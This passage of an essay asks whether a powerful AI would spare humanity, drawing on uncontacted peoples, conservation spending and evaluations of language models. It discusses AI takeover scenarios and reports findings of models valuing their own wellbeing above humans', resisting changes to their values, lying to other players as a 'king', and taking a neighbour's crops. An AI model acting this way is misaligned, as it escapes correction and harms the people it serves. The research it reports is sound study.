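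Until 1987, Brazil's government tried to reach such groups before settlers and road builders did. Its agents left metal tools in the forest as gifts and waited for people to collect them. Contact often brought influenza and measles, to which the groups had no immunity. The Panará, for example, numbered several hundred when agents reached them in 1973, ahead of a new road. Two years later, 79 were alive. According to Survival International, disease typically kills more than 80 percent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon.

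Some of the agents who had led these expeditions, among them Sydney Possuelo, persuaded the government to stop. Since 1987 its policy has been to find out roughly where isolated groups live, keep outsiders off the land, and start contact only if a group is in serious danger.

India eventually adopted a similar policy for North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. A 1956 regulation bars outsiders, but government anthropologists kept visiting and bringing coconuts until the 1990s. Officials now watch from a distance. India did not punish the islanders for killing two fishermen in 2006 or an American missionary in 2018. The missionary had repeatedly tried to contact them, according to Latin America Bureau's *Survival International report*. In 2025 police arrested another American, who had landed on the beach and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke.

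Restraint of this kind can evidently last for decades and survive provocation. But Brazil's agents adopted it only after watching one people after another die. Digital minds could not learn from repeated failures in this way, because there is only one humanity, although they could learn from Brazil's history.

### When somebody wants the land

States have set aside a lot of land for these peoples. The Javari Valley reserve, home to more isolated groups than any other in Brazil, covers about 85,000 square kilometres, or 1 percent of the country. That share is ten million times the one-billionth share that people discuss in connection with AI. Yet Survival International finds that resource extraction threatens 96 percent of isolated groups. Logging threatens nearly 65 percent, mining more than 40 percent and agribusiness more than 20 percent.

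The same organization, which campaigns for these peoples, warns that almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said in Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world’s 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) that he didn't have enough information to endorse the figure, but he agreed that the world is at a tipping point.

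India's record suggests that how it treats isolated peoples depends heavily on what their land is worth. North Sentinel is about 60 square kilometres of forest surrounded by reefs, and no industry needs it. On Great Nicobar, in the same island territory, the government plans a huge industrial port that Survival International says could annihilate the mostly uncontacted Shompen. The Sentinelese also defend their beaches with arrows, so land value may not be the only difference.

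Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, recall that the United States acquired long-term military access to Greenland in 1951 without meaningfully consulting its people. Two years later, the construction of Thule Air Base forced the Inughuit community there to move. They had to leave because their home had become a good place for an airfield, even though their own behavior had not changed.

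When restraint holds against economic pressure, outsiders have usually helped. About 500 Hongana Manyawa live without contact on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, on land that contains valuable nickel. According to Survival International, the mining companies knew for at least a dozen years that they were there and ignored or denied it. After a public campaign began in 2023, one major partner withdrew. In Brazil, members of the neighbouring Guajajara people patrol the forest they share with the Awá.

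International law requires isolated peoples' consent to any activity on their land, and since nobody can ask them, it forbids all such activity, but enforcement falls short. Critics quoted in PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* say that governments treat these peoples as politically marginal because they don't vote and others want their territory. In November 2026, Peru's government blocked a proposal to protect uncontacted people's territory (Heath, 2026, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people's territory*). The Mashco Piro, thought to be the largest uncontacted group in the world, number only about 750.

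If a single AI held all the power, people in a human reserve could not count on this kind of help, because no court or campaign could restrain the AI. If there were several AIs, a few sympathetic ones might defend the reserve as Survival International now defends tribal peoples. They would need to be more effective, since loggers and miners often win despite its campaigns.

### A request for food

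On 16 November 2026, members of an isolated Awá group appeared near the village of Tawari in Maranhão, Brazil. The Associated Press article *A group of isolated Indigenous people in Brazil was seen* (2026) reports that the government took protective measures because of concern about the group's health and threats to its forest. The Awá had asked for food, probably because their habitat was being destroyed, according to Rao (2026) in *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*.

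The request shows a limit of non-interference as a policy. Officials can avoid contacting a group and still fail it if others are cutting down the forest it relies on for food.

The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued against relying on isolation in a 2015 editorial in *Science*, "Protecting isolated tribes". They thought that small isolated groups were unlikely to survive long-term, since an epidemic or a run of bad luck with births could wipe them out, and that contact would come anyway, through loggers, miners or missionaries who bring no doctors. They also doubted that isolation is a free choice, because people who hide out of fear might want contact if they knew it would be safe. They concluded that governments should make contact first, in a planned way, with interpreters and health workers who would stay for more than a year.

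Much of the disagreement is about how likely unplanned contact is and how many people planned contact would kill. If unplanned contact would kill 80 percent of a group and has a 50 percent chance of happening within a generation, the expected loss from waiting is 40 percent, so planned contact would save lives if it killed less than 40 percent of the group. If guards could cut the chance of unplanned contact to 5 percent, planned contact would have to kill less than 4 percent to save lives.

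Survival International called the proposal dangerous and misleading. It replied that isolated peoples do well where their land is safe, and that outsiders have no right to decide for them. On this view, the 50 percent results from policy rather than nature, and calling contact inevitable makes governments less likely to pay for guards. It is also unclear whether a government that can't keep loggers out would keep doctors in a remote forest for a year.

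*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) offers some support for optimism about life after contact. Using censuses of 238 Indigenous societies in Brazil, the researchers found that all had suffered heavy losses but most were growing again within a decade. However, a census of surviving societies leaves out those that contact destroyed.

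I would expect the same argument to apply to extraterrestrial keepers, with an awkward result for the zoo hypothesis.

Keepers would have good reason to stay hidden if they could shut out all other visitors. Otherwise, they would do better to reach us before those visitors did, with their equivalent of doctors.

### Wildlife and the millionth

Protected areas covered about 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4 percent of the sea in 2024, according to that year's *Protected Planet Report* from the United Nations and the International Union for Conservation of Nature. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) found that protected areas in 147 countries tend to be on high or steep ground, far from roads and cities. People most readily protect both nature and isolated peoples where they have little use for the land.

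*Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020) estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conservation in 2019, or about 0.15 percent of world output. Christiano expects people to spend a millionth of human resources on what weak creatures want, and the share spent on conservation was 1,500 times that.

Much of this money does not count towards his claim, because forests also protect water supplies, parks attract tourists, and conservationists usually try to save species rather than individual animals, which they sometimes shoot. His claim still seems to hold without that money. A millionth of world output is now a little over $100 million a year, and the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals alone takes in more than that. A sceptic could answer that the charity spends largely on cats and dogs, which humans bred to be likeable.

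Wildlife keeps declining. The 2024 *Living Planet Report* from the conservation group WWF found that the wild vertebrate populations it tracks shrank by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2020. Because this is an average across populations, it doesn't mean that 73 percent of all animals were lost. Deutz and colleagues estimated that governments spent $274 billion to $542 billion a year on farming, forestry and fishing subsidies that harm nature, at least twice what the world spent on conserving it. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

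An agent can devote far more than a millionth of its resources to weaker beings and still do them enormous harm. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, which is only that humans won't kill animals for trivial gains. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, so humans would have to give up a great deal to leave all wild animals in peace, whereas a mature AI might need only a billionth of its resources to spare humans. The human record is a better guide to the early period after a takeover, when digital minds would still want much of the Earth.

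### Asking models whom they value

A simple way to study an AI system's regard for others is to give it choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property, by replying with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then gave each of 500 outcomes a score, or utility, that best predicted the choices. Larger models were more consistent. The largest had circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples.

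To compare different kinds of beings, the researchers varied the number *N* of each and fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the kind. Two quantities are worth the same to the model if their utilities are equal. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. A model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them outright.

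Because the curve is logarithmic, every doubling of the number of people adds the same value. Going from one person to 8,000 would add about 9*a*, and going from 8,000 to 8 billion only about another 14*a*. An AI with these preferences might keep a small human reserve and use the rest of the Earth for something else. Nobody knows whether the curve holds for such numbers, and GPT-4o is an old model.

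In other results, more capable models tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but they also more strongly opposed future changes to their own values. More capable models also had more similar preferences, probably because developers train them on overlapping data. If that trend continues, either all AIs or none of them might want to spare humans.

### Animals in the way of a task

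Models may act differently when they have a job to do. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the tools to book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. For a customer who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, for example, the model could choose from seven options, including a bullfight and a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls. Across 13 scenarios, an agent choosing at random would have avoided exploiting animals 65 percent of the time. No model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each scored 19 percent.

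Chance is a harsh baseline for the models, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the request. Human travel agents might well book the bullfight too, but nobody has yet tested them. When the models' instructions described the agency as favouring what is good for "the people, animals, and places" on a trip, the models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

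The models were also inconsistent about animal welfare. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They did better on activities where animal welfare made up more of the public discussion, though 13 scenarios are few for such a comparison. If models do learn which groups to protect based on how often people complain, humans have an advantage over camels, because people have written a great deal about not wanting AIs to kill them.

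*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would use fuel to spare animals. Nine models drove simulated tractors to harvest corn and made 7,201 decisions about obstacles. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, usually using 2 of its 208 units. No tractor ran out of fuel. Rocks damaged the tractor, and all nine models avoided almost every one, so they were able to steer around obstacles. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animals, depending on whether the instructions listed morality among the things that counted towards their score.

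| Model | Morality counts | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last column is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AIs will care slightly by default. Even a tiny concern for animals should have been enough to make a model swerve, since the fuel had no other use. DeepSeek's model considered whether it was supposed to avoid the pig, found no penalty in the instructions, and drove on. It may have cared about real pigs but not about a pig in a game. The models had instructions to act as though the shift were real, but several still called it a game or a simulation.

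The middle column shows that a single line in the prompt can lead models to spare many more animals, but other lines can have the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 18 percent of the animals when the prompt included a short section on how the tractor works, and only about 3 percent when it didn't. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 39 and 4 percent. Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 4.5 to 94.3 percent when the researchers turned off its ability to reason before answering.

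All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals partly because they were someone's property. Humans in a reserve would be more like the boars, since they would have no owner to compensate.

The models also took corn from the neighbour's field, and mentioning morality made no significant difference to how much they took. The game prompted them to make a decision about each animal but never about the corn. This counts somewhat against the hope that AIs will respect other people's boundaries even if they care little about the people. An AI expanding its industry would seldom be prompted to decide whether to go around someone.

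### Civilizations, kings and allies

In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played civilizations of unequal power. The militarist civilizations set out to annihilate weaker ones, but the researchers had programmed them to attack any weaker civilization they found, so this result doesn't show what the models would have chosen. The paper nevertheless presents it as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against contacting aliens. A less circular finding is that when news took time to arrive, militarists still attacked less developed civilizations at once, but prepared for war first when the other side was their equal or better.

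In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) left the choice to the models. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. If less than $12 remained after a round, the pool collapsed. Otherwise it doubled, up to $120. Each round, a player earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained.

Most models kept the pool going when all four players had equal power. Borah then let one player move last, either as a "boss" with the same $30 limit as everyone else or as a "king" who could take everything that was left. Across eleven models, the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king, and 87.3 percent with a king who could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

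This is better evidence of short-sightedness than of cruelty. Suppose each of the three weaker players takes $15. If the king also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles back to $120, and he earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20 in every round, or 240 over the game. If he instead takes the remaining $75, he earns 25 once and the game ends. Even a completely selfish king should therefore hold back until the last round and then take everything.

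In the games that lasted to the final round, kings played by GPT-4o and o3, two of the better-performing models, took little at first and a large share at the end. Thompson's secure ruler behaves the same way, sparing people for as long as they are productive. The kings' restraint ended when there was no more future income to protect, so restraint in this game is not evidence of concern for the weaker players.

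Having a king also undermined cooperation among people in the experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker from which Borah adapted the game. In that experiment, groups of four played a single round. GPT-4o's kings came closest to the human ones, while smaller models' kings took three to four times as much.

Adl and Williams had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in 3,604 games based on a real dispute, the American push to acquire Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Aggression fell back to near its usual level when the instructions stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Reminders of a norm also led to better treatment of the weak on the simulated farm.

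### From a test to a position of power

When a reader asked Soares why the apparent kindness of language models didn't count against his view, he answered that a model can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. Even if it did care about something, he would expect it to care about things that usually accompany human welfare but would no longer do so once the AI was powerful enough to pursue them to extremes.

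Christiano, by contrast, thinks that learning from people might actually make an AI a little kind. If so, kind behaviour is some evidence that a model cares, though perhaps not much. Suppose a model that cares behaves kindly in 95 percent of tests, and a model that doesn't care does so in 80 percent because training rewards kind behaviour. One kind result then raises the odds that the model cares by a factor of only about 1.2, while one unkind result lowers them by a factor of four. The unkind result is more informative in this example, unless the model treated the test as a game.

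Models also may not have a general level of kindness to measure. Of the four models that took both the travel test and the farm test, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in one and last in the other. Brazilek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models were readier to justify harm to farmed animals than to other animals, the reverse of what they did with a tractor. Humans are no more consistent. The travel study cites surveys in which tourists express concern for animals but still book the elephant ride.

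Borah had people classify samples of the models' reasoning as cooperative or selfish. In the game where the king could lie, GPT-4o's reasoning was cooperative 88 percent of the time when it played a weaker party and 50 percent of the time when it played the king. There were only about ten samples for each model and role. The models playing the king also controlled only pretend money, and the experimenter could switch off the computers they ran on.
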